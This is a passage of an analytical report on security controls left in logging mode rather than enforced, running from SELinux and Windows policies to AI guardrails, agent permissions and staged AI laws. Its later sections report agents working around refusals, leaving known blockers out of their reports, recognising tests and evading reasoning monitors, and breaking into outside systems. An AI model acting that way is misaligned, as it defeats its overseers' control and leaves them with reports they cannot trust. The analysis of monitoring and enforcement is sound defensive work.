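Google's developers also reduced what the unconfined domains could do. In the development code, even an unconfined domain could not read the kernel's memory through the usual device files, load a new policy or switch SELinux to permissive mode.

Tests kept manufacturers from undoing this work. The policy contains "neverallow" rules, which list permissions that nobody may add. If a manufacturer's rule grants one of them, the policy does not compile. Smalley gives the example of a service that needed to read and write two of a phone's storage partitions directly. The obvious rule would have given it access to every partition and failed the check. The solution was to give those two partitions their own label and allow the service access to that label alone. Google's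 compatibility tests repeat the check on the finished phone and confirm that services are running in the right domains.

According to Smalley, SELinux enforcement in Android 4.4 prevented attackers from exploiting a flaw in `vold`. The flaw had allowed attackers to gain full control of Android devices since 2010, and Google did not fix it until version 4.4.3. In permissive mode, SELinux would only have logged the attempt.

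The Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Security Features*, from the rules for a later Android version, extends the enforcing-mode requirement to manufacturers' own domains. It also forbids manufacturers to let users or app developers configure SELinux. An Android user therefore can't turn enforcement off because a program stopped working, as Wallen did on Linux.

Google had advantages that an ordinary company lacks. It wrote most of the policy once for a huge number of similar devices, and it could deny compatible status to phones that failed the tests. Apps also reach the rest of the system through standard interfaces, so their needs are more predictable than those of programs on an office computer. The same timetable might have failed in a company where each department had its own forgotten software, such as a tax tool.

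### Temporary permissive domains in Fedora and Red Hat

Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, enforces SELinux by default but regularly adds policies for more programs. Its developers made each new domain permissive for a limited time while the rest of the system stayed in enforcing mode.

The idea for permissive domains came from customers on Wall Street, according to a message in *Add SELinux permissive domains to fedora kernels*. They wanted to test a policy for an application, distribute it to their machines in permissive mode, run it for a couple of months and then enforce it. The message suggested that Fedora could do something similar with its own new policies.

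By 2009, Fedora generally kept new SELinux domains permissive until the end of the release in which they appeared. A user, Göran Uddeborg, had noticed that the domain for `ntop`, a network monitoring program, was permissive although he had not knowingly made it so. In *The story behind by default permissive domains*, Walsh (2009) replied that the developers had added the `ntop` policy in Fedora 12 and would enforce it in Fedora 13. In a second message, Walsh explained that they wanted to collect as many log messages as possible during that time to make it feasible to remove the permissive setting.

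Someone still had to remove Fedora's permissive domains from the file that listed them. In *Remove permissive domains in F17 from F18*, Walsh deleted 161 lines from that file. Keeping the exceptions in one place made this simple, because a developer preparing a release could see them all at once.

A release timetable may also help with procrastination. Take the manager in the earlier example, who kept postponing a 10-unit job because each week of delay added only 1 unit and future costs counted at 0.8 of their size. Suppose this manager can switch only when a new release comes out, every 26 weeks:

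```
switch in this release:  10
switch in the next one:  0.8 × (10 + 26) = 28.8
```

The same manager would now switch at once. There is no evidence that Fedora's developers tended to procrastinate or chose the timetable for this reason, but the example shows why a few fixed opportunities to enforce can work better than being free to enforce on any Monday.

Some permissive domains lasted longer in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the commercial product. In September 2017, Vrabec's *RHEL-7.5 should NOT contain any permissive domains* listed six that were still permissive by default. In April 2018, Red Hat released an update that made all six enforcing.

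Red Hat faced the same job again in version 9. Its *Remove domains from permissive* noted that Fedora had confined several of the domains for some time and had since needed few changes to their policies. Red Hat then took four services out of permissive mode. The job would count as finished when no domains were permissive except one named exception, `rhcd_t`. An organisation could use the same test for its own exceptions. A single command checks it, and an old exception stays visible until somebody deals with it.

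According to these records, the developers returned to the list several times over about 15 years. The records don't show how many domains missed their original deadline or how many programs broke when enforcement began.

### Switches that the vendor operates

Microsoft has gone further and moved some controls to enforcement itself. An administrator who does nothing then ends up with an enforcing control.

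Smart App Control, the Windows 11 feature that turns itself on or off after an evaluation, is the most automatic example. The owner does not have to write an allowlist, because Microsoft's cloud service judges whether a program is safe, and Windows checks the program's digital signature if the service cannot tell. At first, the feature was available only on new installations of Windows, and anyone who turned it off had to reset or reinstall Windows to get it back. These limits avoided many of the old programs that cause false positives, so the method has been tested on the devices where application control is easiest. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many devices end up enforcing it.

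Conditional Access is a set of rules in Microsoft's cloud sign-in service that a company can use, for example, to require a second proof of identity from administrators. In November 2023, Microsoft announced that it would add ready-made policies to customers' accounts in report-only mode. Customers had 90 days to review a policy, exclude particular users or turn it off. If they did nothing, Microsoft would enforce the policy.

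These policies deal directly with postponement, though they are not allowlists of programs. Enforcement begins after 90 days unless a manager acts to prevent it. If nobody reads the notice, however, a company might discover a forgotten automated account only when that account can no longer sign in.

### Two Microsoft deadlines with different results

The method depends on the vendor keeping to its date. In May 2022, Microsoft released an update to fix flaws in how Windows domain controllers, the servers that check sign-ins on a company's network, matched certificates to user accounts. An attacker could exploit a weak match to sign in as somebody else. Before enforcing strong matching, Microsoft had the servers run in what it called compatibility mode, where they accepted most weakly matched certificates and logged a warning, but refused certificates older than the account.

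Microsoft first planned full enforcement for May 2023, then moved the date to November 2023 and later to February 2025. Administrators could still switch back to compatibility mode until September 2025, so the warning stage that Microsoft had planned to end after a year remained available for more than three years.

Each delay gave companies more time to replace certificates and probably prevented some failed sign-ins, but it also gave administrators a reason to expect another delay. An administrator who hurried to meet the first date was 21 months early and may be slower next time. Still, there was always a deadline, and enforcement eventually applied to companies that would not have chosen it.

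In 2019, Microsoft announced that an update in January 2020 would make domain controllers require LDAP signing by default. Programs use LDAP to look up users and computers in a company's directory, and signing the requests stops an attacker from altering them in transit. Microsoft postponed the change to March 2020, but the March update added only logging and new settings and left the default unchanged. Microsoft did not require signing by default until Windows Server 2025, and then only for new directories.

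Both changes could lock people out, so that risk alone does not explain why Microsoft enforced one and deferred the other. The certificate change finished fixing specific flaws, which may have made it harder to abandon. LDAP also connects Windows networks to printers, storage devices and business software from many other companies, which Microsoft could not update itself. These explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to test them.

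The LDAP case also suggests that a vendor can partly solve the problem by enforcing a rule only in new installations, where nothing depends on the old behaviour yet. Protection then spreads as customers replace their systems, which may take many years.

### An order with a deadline

On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01 to federal civilian agencies. It dealt with web encryption and email, and its DMARC rules followed the usual sequence of logging and then enforcement:

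1. Within 90 days, agencies had to publish at least `p=none` for their main domains, with an address for reports.
2. Within a year, they had to move to `p=reject`.

Agencies also had to submit a plan and then report their progress every 30 days until they finished, so the department could notice if an agency had stopped at the first step.

Domain owners and agencies largely did what the rules required of them. The large mail providers' 2024 rules accepted `p=none`, and many domain owners went no further. The American order required the enforcing setting by a set date, and agencies moved quickly.

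The order was one of several differences. The department had authority over the agencies, while Google and Yahoo were setting conditions for millions of senders, including very small ones. Federal agencies also have IT staff, and many of their domains send no email. An owner can set such a domain to `p=reject` with almost no risk, because there is no legitimate mail to lose. A high compliance figure would therefore overstate how many agencies had found every legitimate sender, which is the hard part. Counting only the domains that send mail would be more informative.

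The revised DMARC standard, RFC 9989, gives domain owners a clearer way to declare a test. Under the old standard, an owner could use a `pct` tag to ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail. The new standard drops that tag and adds `t=y`, which owners use to tell receivers that they are still testing the policy and don't want it applied in full. Researchers could use the tag to distinguish owners who plan to have failing mail rejected, and so publish `p=reject` with `t=y`, from owners at `p=none`, who may have no such plan. But the tag has no expiry date, so an owner can leave it in place as easily as `p=none`.

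### Controls that a provider can turn on for everyone

Some protections have spread without most website owners doing anything. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that 358,115 sites, about 44% of those that responded, used a key exchange method meant to resist future quantum computers. The method had been a research curiosity a couple of years earlier. Helme attributes the change to Cloudflare and Google, which turned it on by default for the many sites they serve.

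Helme counted 170,057 sites with an enforcing CSP header after more than a decade of growth. Only 318 of them (0.2%) used the directive he considers the strongest defence against one important type of script injection.

The difference is mostly in what the provider needs to know. Cloudflare can turn on the new key method without knowing anything about a site's pages, because the browser and server use it if both support it and an older one if they don't. To write a strict CSP, Cloudflare would have to know which scripts the site's owner wants, and a wrong guess could break a shop's checkout. The quick spread of the new encryption therefore doesn't show that a provider could enforce allowlists equally fast.

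Defaults can spread logging as easily as enforcement. Helme found 289,021 sites with a header that tells browsers where to send reports, and about 97% of them directed reports to a single Cloudflare address. Cloudflare turns on network error reporting for its customers by default, and these reports can't break a page. Shopify's default similarly spread the use of CSP's report-only mode.

A provider can enforce even a default-deny policy for everyone if it controls enough of the system, as Google did with Android. Google wrote the rules for Android's own services and made manufacturers write the rules for theirs. A company that builds its customers' websites from standard templates is in a somewhat similar position, because it knows most of the scripts in advance. It would still need a way for customers to add their own scripts.

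Suppliers can also carry out a timetable for their customers. Website certificates, which browsers use to check a site's identity, have had a maximum life of 200 days since 15 March 2026. Three months later, Helme found 21,966 certificates with a life of exactly 199 days. The limit will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. Owners who have automated their renewals will hardly notice, because the companies that issue the certificates apply each new limit.

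## Do AI guardrails and agent permissions get left in logging mode?

Amazon and Microsoft both offer filters for AI models that can record a violation and let it through. Their documentation doesn't include how many customers leave these settings on, so it doesn't show how often AI controls stay in logging mode. False positives, changing software and unequal blame cause similar problems for AI controls and older ones. But an AI agent can respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the job, so a log is a less reliable guide to what would happen under enforcement for agents than for ordinary programs.

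### Filters that detect without blocking

Suppose shop.example adds a chatbot to its website with a guardrail, a set of filters that check what customers write and what the model answers. The shop uses Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, when a filter finds something, the guardrail can block the text, mask personal details such as names, or only report what it found, which AWS calls detect mode.

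The shop might use it as follows:

1. The administrator sets the strength of the violence filter to high. At that strength, the filter acts even if it has only low confidence that a text is violent.
2. The administrator sets the action for customers' messages to `NONE`. The model's answers have their own setting.
3. A customer asks which knife is best for cutting up a chicken. The filter detects violence with low confidence, the chatbot answers anyway, and the shop's application receives a record that includes these lines:

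```
"type": "VIOLENCE",
"confidence": "LOW",
"filterStrength": "HIGH",
"detected": true,
"action": "NONE"
```

4. The administrator recognises a false positive, lowers the strength to medium and tries the question again.
5. Once the results look right, the administrator changes the action to `BLOCK`.

The record is clearer than an SELinux message, which contains the word "denied" even when the access succeeded. But the guardrail returns the record to the shop's application, and unless someone arranges to save it, the filter has no more effect than a report-only Content Security Policy without a reporting address.

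AWS added detect mode to Bedrock Guardrails in April 2025. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) describes it as a preview of a policy's results before deployment. AWS says customers should deploy a guardrail only after confirming that it works as expected. Like the instructions for SELinux and App Control, this guidance sets a condition for deployment but no date.

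Unlike most of the controls in the earlier sections, content filters are default-allow. The shop can't list every acceptable sentence, so the filter allows anything it doesn't recognise as harmful. A filter in detect mode is therefore more like the Irish health service's antivirus software than an allowlist.

Microsoft's filters block by default, and customers need Microsoft's approval to switch them to "Annotate only", which returns the filter's findings without blocking anything. A new App Control policy, by contrast, starts in logging mode. Requiring approval should reduce the number of customers who end up in logging mode by accident.

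The approval rule still allows testing. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, a customer can receive findings for severity levels that the filter does not block. Each finding gives the category (hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm), the severity and whether the filter removed the text. A company that blocks only high-severity content can therefore see how much more text it would lose by also blocking medium-severity content, just as a website can enforce a loose CSP while testing a stricter one.

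When the filter blocks something, the application receives an error or a notice that the filter cut the answer short, according to Microsoft. Developers are more likely to notice these messages than to notice that a filter isn't running. Some users of Microsoft's older agent service have reported that a custom filter worked in the test window but not when an agent called the same model.

### Permissions for AI agents

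An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its permissions determine which tools it may use and what it may do with them. These permissions can be default-deny, which makes them a closer match to application control.

In June 2026, AWS introduced an API that lets developers check individual steps of an agent's work. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) notes that an agent may take dozens of steps to answer one request, and that the risk differs from step to step. A developer might check a web page for hidden instructions before the agent reads it, and check the agent's reply for personal details before it goes out.

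The new checks only detect problems. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* says that each check returns a score between 0 and 1 and leaves the application to decide what to do. The developer's code might block a step if the score exceeds 0.8, ask the user if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise continue. If the code only stores the scores, the checks are in effect permanently in logging mode. An auditor would have to read the code to find this out, because there is no "audit" or "enforce" setting to look up.

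Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review that blocks commands it judges unsafe. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, a second AI model judges whether they are safe. If the second model blocks a command, it also tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes this process and reports tests of how agents react to it.

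Automatic review removes one obstacle to enforcement, the backlog of legitimate requests waiting for approval. The second model can judge each command as it arrives, even if nobody listed it in advance. But the organisation has to accept that the second model will sometimes reject safe commands and allow unsafe ones.

### How many organisations enforce their limits?

Outsiders can't count how many AI guardrails are in detect mode because the settings are in private accounts. App Control policies can't be counted over the internet for the same reason. AWS and Microsoft run the filters, so they could count each customer's settings. For agents, even the provider may not know whether a high score blocks anything, because the customer's own code can decide that.

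A survey that asked managers only whether they have guardrails would count companies whose guardrails block nothing. A better question would be whether the company's agent could take a particular action, such as sending a customer list to an outside address, and what would stop it. Who funds the survey also matters, because a firm that sells enforcement products gains from finding that few companies enforce. Companies answering questions about their own agents also have an incentive to sound careful. A harmless test on a sample of real agents would be better evidence than a vendor's survey or a company's own answers.

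Without such a count, the 52% of websites that tested a CSP and never enforced one can't serve as an estimate for AI. The reasons those sites never enforced one are easier to compare with AI.

### What carries over from older controls

False positives matter more for agents than for chatbots because one wrong block can interrupt a long task. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of steps, independently of one another. A chatbot user who asks one question has a 1% chance of running into this. For an agent that needs 40 steps, the chance of at least one wrong block is:

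```
1 − 0.99^40 = about 33%
```

To keep 95% of these tasks free of wrong blocks, the guardrail could wrongly block no more than about 0.13% of steps. The agent may recover from some blocks, so the figures overstate the number of failed tasks. Still, a guardrail that looks accurate on single questions may be too disruptive for an agent, and a company that discovers this has a good reason to go back to logging mode.

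Monitors of AI agents also produce a lot of minor alerts. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade the results from 0 to 4. The monitor gave grade 1 or 2 to 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, and grade 3 or higher to 34 tasks. At two minutes each, a person would need about 250 hours to read the minor cases and just over an hour to read the serious ones. Many of the minor flags concern real faults, such as overstating success, but reviewers depend on the monitor to rank them correctly. Grade 4, for actions that form part of a broader plan against the user's wishes, has so far appeared only as a false alarm or in artificial tests, so reviewers who know this may be slow to believe the first real case.

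AI workloads also change when a company replaces the model, even if its staff keep doing the same work. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and the GPT-6.2 card 75 days later, on 17 November. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags of grade 3 or higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. A permission policy based on Sol's log would be partly out of date for Astra. If an administrator waits for a stable log before enforcing a policy, a new model could arrive first.

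As with application control, a manager deciding whether to enforce or wait risks more blame for enforcing. The pressure to wait is even greater if the company bought the agents to save time.

### How an agent reacts to a refusal

Logging mode doesn't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, because it never blocks the agent. An ordinary program that can't open a file does what its developers wrote for that case, but an agent can choose what to do next to complete its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare a budget but does not want it to read the salary file. In logging mode, the agent reads the file and the control records the access. Under enforcement, the agent might ask its user for the salary total, finish the budget without it, or look for the salaries somewhere else.

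OpenAI ran two tests that began just after a refusal. In one, Auto-review had rejected a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, nearly always by trying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In the other, the agent met a restriction in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. In 64% of runs, Sol looked for another way to do what the restriction was meant to prevent, compared with 19% for Astra.

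Suppose Astra's log contains 1,000 violations and the administrator starts to enforce the policy. If the 19% applied, about 190 refusals would lead an agent to try something else, and the policy might allow some of those attempts. In that case, blocking 1,000 actions would prevent fewer than 1,000 of the results the company wanted to avoid. The real number could be much lower or higher, because OpenAI ran the tests on its own model, most situations in the second test were low-stakes, and the agents ran without safeguards that might have stopped them.

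The large difference between the two tests is useful to anyone writing a policy because it may come from how the refusals were worded. Auto-review's message tells the agent that its command was judged unsafe and that it should not try similar ones, while a bare error may look like a technical fault to be solved. OpenAI didn't design the tests to compare messages, so other differences may explain the results, but a company could easily try both kinds of refusal on its own agents.

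The same system card traces much of the misbehaviour in coding to agents that are too eager to finish and treat any action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it, which is in effect a default-allow policy. The case for a default-deny control outside the model is stronger because the organisation can't rely on such an agent to infer what else is prohibited.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes another reaction to refusals, which it calls blocker deception. According to the card's summary, as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Employees call the help desk when a control blocks their program, but if an agent doesn't mention that a control stopped it, the user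 may receive incomplete work and not know why. The administrator should therefore rely on the control's record of blocks, not the agent's account.

### Speed, and models that notice a test

An agent can take many actions while a person is still reviewing the first alert. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. That is much faster than the Irish health service, which did not stop its attackers in 44 days, but an agent taking one action every ten seconds could take 900 in two and a half hours. The monitoring could limit the damage from such a run but could not prevent whatever the agent did before it was flagged.

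Rein adds that people should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted and protect the systems that record them, because a capable agent might tamper with its own log. So far, agents seem fairly bad at hiding what they did and have left plenty of evidence.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work from which OpenAI built the simulation. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the cases in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, so test awareness doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. However, a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

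GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning has little value where it matters, or soon will have little, but accepts that monitoring that also covers the model's actions can still catch some sabotage attempts. For older software, a small trial under enforcement was the best check on a policy. Such a trial is still worth running with agents if it uses ordinary work and ordinary accounts, because agents might behave unusually well in a special test environment.

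### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both logs and blocks what its agents do inside the company. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring that takes place after the event separately from "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers. (A classifier is a program that sorts requests or actions by risk.)

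METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

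Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, but it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Their finding is about how well the monitoring works, so it is not evidence that Anthropic logs where it should block. But if the models' limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, Anthropic will need better controls as its models improve, and a log that few people can act on in time will not be enough.

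An organisation can also believe that a control is working when part of it is not. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, in connection with chemical and biological risks.

### The case against blocking early

Early enforcement can make people less safe if it drives them to tools that nobody monitors. If security controls keep blocking an approved agent, a developer may paste the company's code into a chatbot on a personal account, where the company can neither log nor block what happens.

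Invented figures show how much of this a company could tolerate. Suppose 1,000 developers would cause one serious incident a year with an enforced agent, four with an agent that is only logged, and ten with unmonitored tools. If a share *s* of them switch to unmonitored tools after enforcement begins, the expected number of incidents is:

```
1 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 1 + 9s
```

This equals four, the figure for logging, when *s* is one third, so enforcement is safer than logging only if fewer than a third of developers switch. A company can roughly estimate *s* from how much use of the approved agent falls in a trial. It also has to count the useful work lost to enforcement, which could justify logging even if few developers switch.

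The argument for logging mode is strongest when a company is new to agents and doesn't know what permissions they need. It weakens if the company learns nothing from its log, because blocking will be just as disruptive next year. A serious incident can also change a company's mind quickly. After OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and testing. It later added safeguards for Astra and paused noncompliant internal work until it complied.

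### Responses between logging and refusal

The choice is wider for AI than for most older controls, because a guardrail can change what happens to a request without refusing it.

| Response | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask personal details | The text without the details | Works only for information that the filter can recognise |
| Send the request to a weaker model | An answer from the weaker model | A wrong decision is easy to miss |
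| Ask the user to approve the action | A pause before the agent continues | A busy user may approve without reading |
| Have a second model review the action | The action, or a refusal with a reason | The second model can be wrong |
| Alert a person who can stop the agent | Normal work until that person steps in | The agent may already have done harm |

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Rerouting requests makes a false positive less of a problem for the user, since a harmless question still gets an answer. The company can therefore set the filter to catch more, and has less reason to switch it off when people complain. But a user who receives a slightly worse answer may not realise that a filter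 was responsible, so the mistake may go unreported, as it does in logging mode. Switching models halfway through an agent's task is also riskier than switching for a single question, because the weaker model has to finish work that may be too difficult for it.

Asking for approval can help a great deal with a model that otherwise oversteps. In tests designed to tempt agents into mistakes at work, OpenAI told the agents when to stop and ask the user. Harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra's data leaks did not fall. These instructions work only if the agent follows them, whereas a control that holds a payment until the user approves it would not depend on the agent's cooperation.

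A company can choose among these responses by asking whether it could undo the action. Anthropic similarly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its risk report. Reading a log the next morning may be good enough if an agent edits a draft and the company keeps old versions, but it is too late if the agent has paid an invoice, deleted the only copy of a file or emailed a customer. Enforcing limits on those few actions first also gives the administrator a much shorter allowlist to get right.

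## Do staged AI laws and company commitments reach enforcement?

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, the date the EU's AI Act had set two years earlier. But the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. Companies can change their own commitments more easily. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a written promise to pause training, then chose to delay training in November.

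We can compare these cases with a control in logging mode by asking whether the condition for moving from reporting to restriction is written down, whether the move has a date, and who can postpone it.

| Rule or commitment | Written condition for restriction | Date | Who can postpone or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines for developers of general-purpose models | None apart from the date | 2 August 2026, kept | European Parliament and Council |
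| EU rules for high-risk systems | None apart from the dates | August 2026 and August 2027, moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | European Parliament and Council |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Stronger safeguards at two levels of dangerous ability | None | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's proposed limits for all AI companies | Proof of safeguards before passing each limit, with no limit set yet | None | Undecided |

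This comparison is only an analogy, and the lawmakers and companies don't make it themselves. It fits best where a rule first requires companies to report a practice and is later supposed to stop it.

### A date that the EU kept

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the fines for breaking them did not apply until a year later, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*.

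That year resembled logging mode in one respect, since the rules applied but the Commission could not yet punish a developer for breaking them. It ended without anyone having to certify that companies were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, could have moved the date by amending the law, but they left it unchanged while amending other parts that summer.

The Commission soon had a possible case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, but the Commission has confirmed only that it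 is assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested at the time. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. OpenAI's breach also happened before the Commission could impose fines, which may give the company's lawyers a second argument.

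The analogy with security controls is weak here. SELinux starts blocking as soon as it is set to enforcing mode, but a law that has come into force depends on officials to choose a case, gather evidence and defend their decision in court. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had only asked these two companies questions.

### Dates that the EU moved

The high-risk rules are closer to a default-deny control, because a company may not sell AI for uses such as screening job applicants unless the system meets requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later.

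One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

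In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case that took too long. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. This was probably wise, because the standards bodies had already missed two deadlines. If the rules had waited only for the standards, they would have had the same problem as an administrator who waits for a clean log before enforcing a policy.

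Lawmakers have now shown that they will also move a fixed date at short notice. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the delay on 29 June, less than five weeks before the first rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that slower competitors could put off.

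Some critics of the postponement don't want faster restriction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies and that the EU postponed them without fixing them. If that is right, companies may well ask for another postponement in 2027 for the same reasons.

### Laws that only require disclosure

Some American rules require only reports. They are unfinished restrictions only if their authors planned a next stage.

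California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can enforce these duties by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no later stage that would restrict the models themselves. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to impose restrictions in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill.

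New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the prohibition, rather than delaying it, and brought the text closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

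President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is harder to classify. Companies had to report on any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the results of safety tests. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The two thresholds are related:

```
10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second
    = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days
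```

A cluster at the second threshold could therefore train a model at the first in 12 days at full capacity, though in practice it would take longer. The order gave the government advance notice of such models but no new power to stop them. Some officials may have hoped to use the reports as a basis for restrictions later, but they had no written condition or date for doing so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

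A government can also restrict models without a reporting stage. Parekh (2026) mentions in passing in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then limited access to OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and apply stronger security and tighter limits on use at each higher level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy set a written condition for restriction, but Anthropic itself judged whether a model had met it.

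In May 2025, a threshold in Anthropic's policy led the company to add stricter protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had revised the policy so that the required security had to stop a narrower group of insiders.

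In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But it turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting its models from theft. It also began publishing risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed, so in terms of the analogy it increased its reporting and gave up an automatic restriction.

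Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a commitment when it withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if only the most careful company stops, the others will carry on and the careful one will lose its influence. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company has the safeguards it needs, and Anthropic withdrew its own as the safeguards for the next levels were becoming hard to achieve alone.

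Anthropic lists three more revisions by the end of May 2026, one of which changed a capability threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. Like an allowlist, a policy for a fast-changing technology needs corrections, but an outsider has to compare versions to tell whether a change corrected the policy or weakened it.

### OpenAI's thresholds and training pauses

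OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough, so it could end the halt by writing that standard.

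GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach it in cybersecurity, and announced more monitoring and tighter security for the company's research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing work and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

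OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

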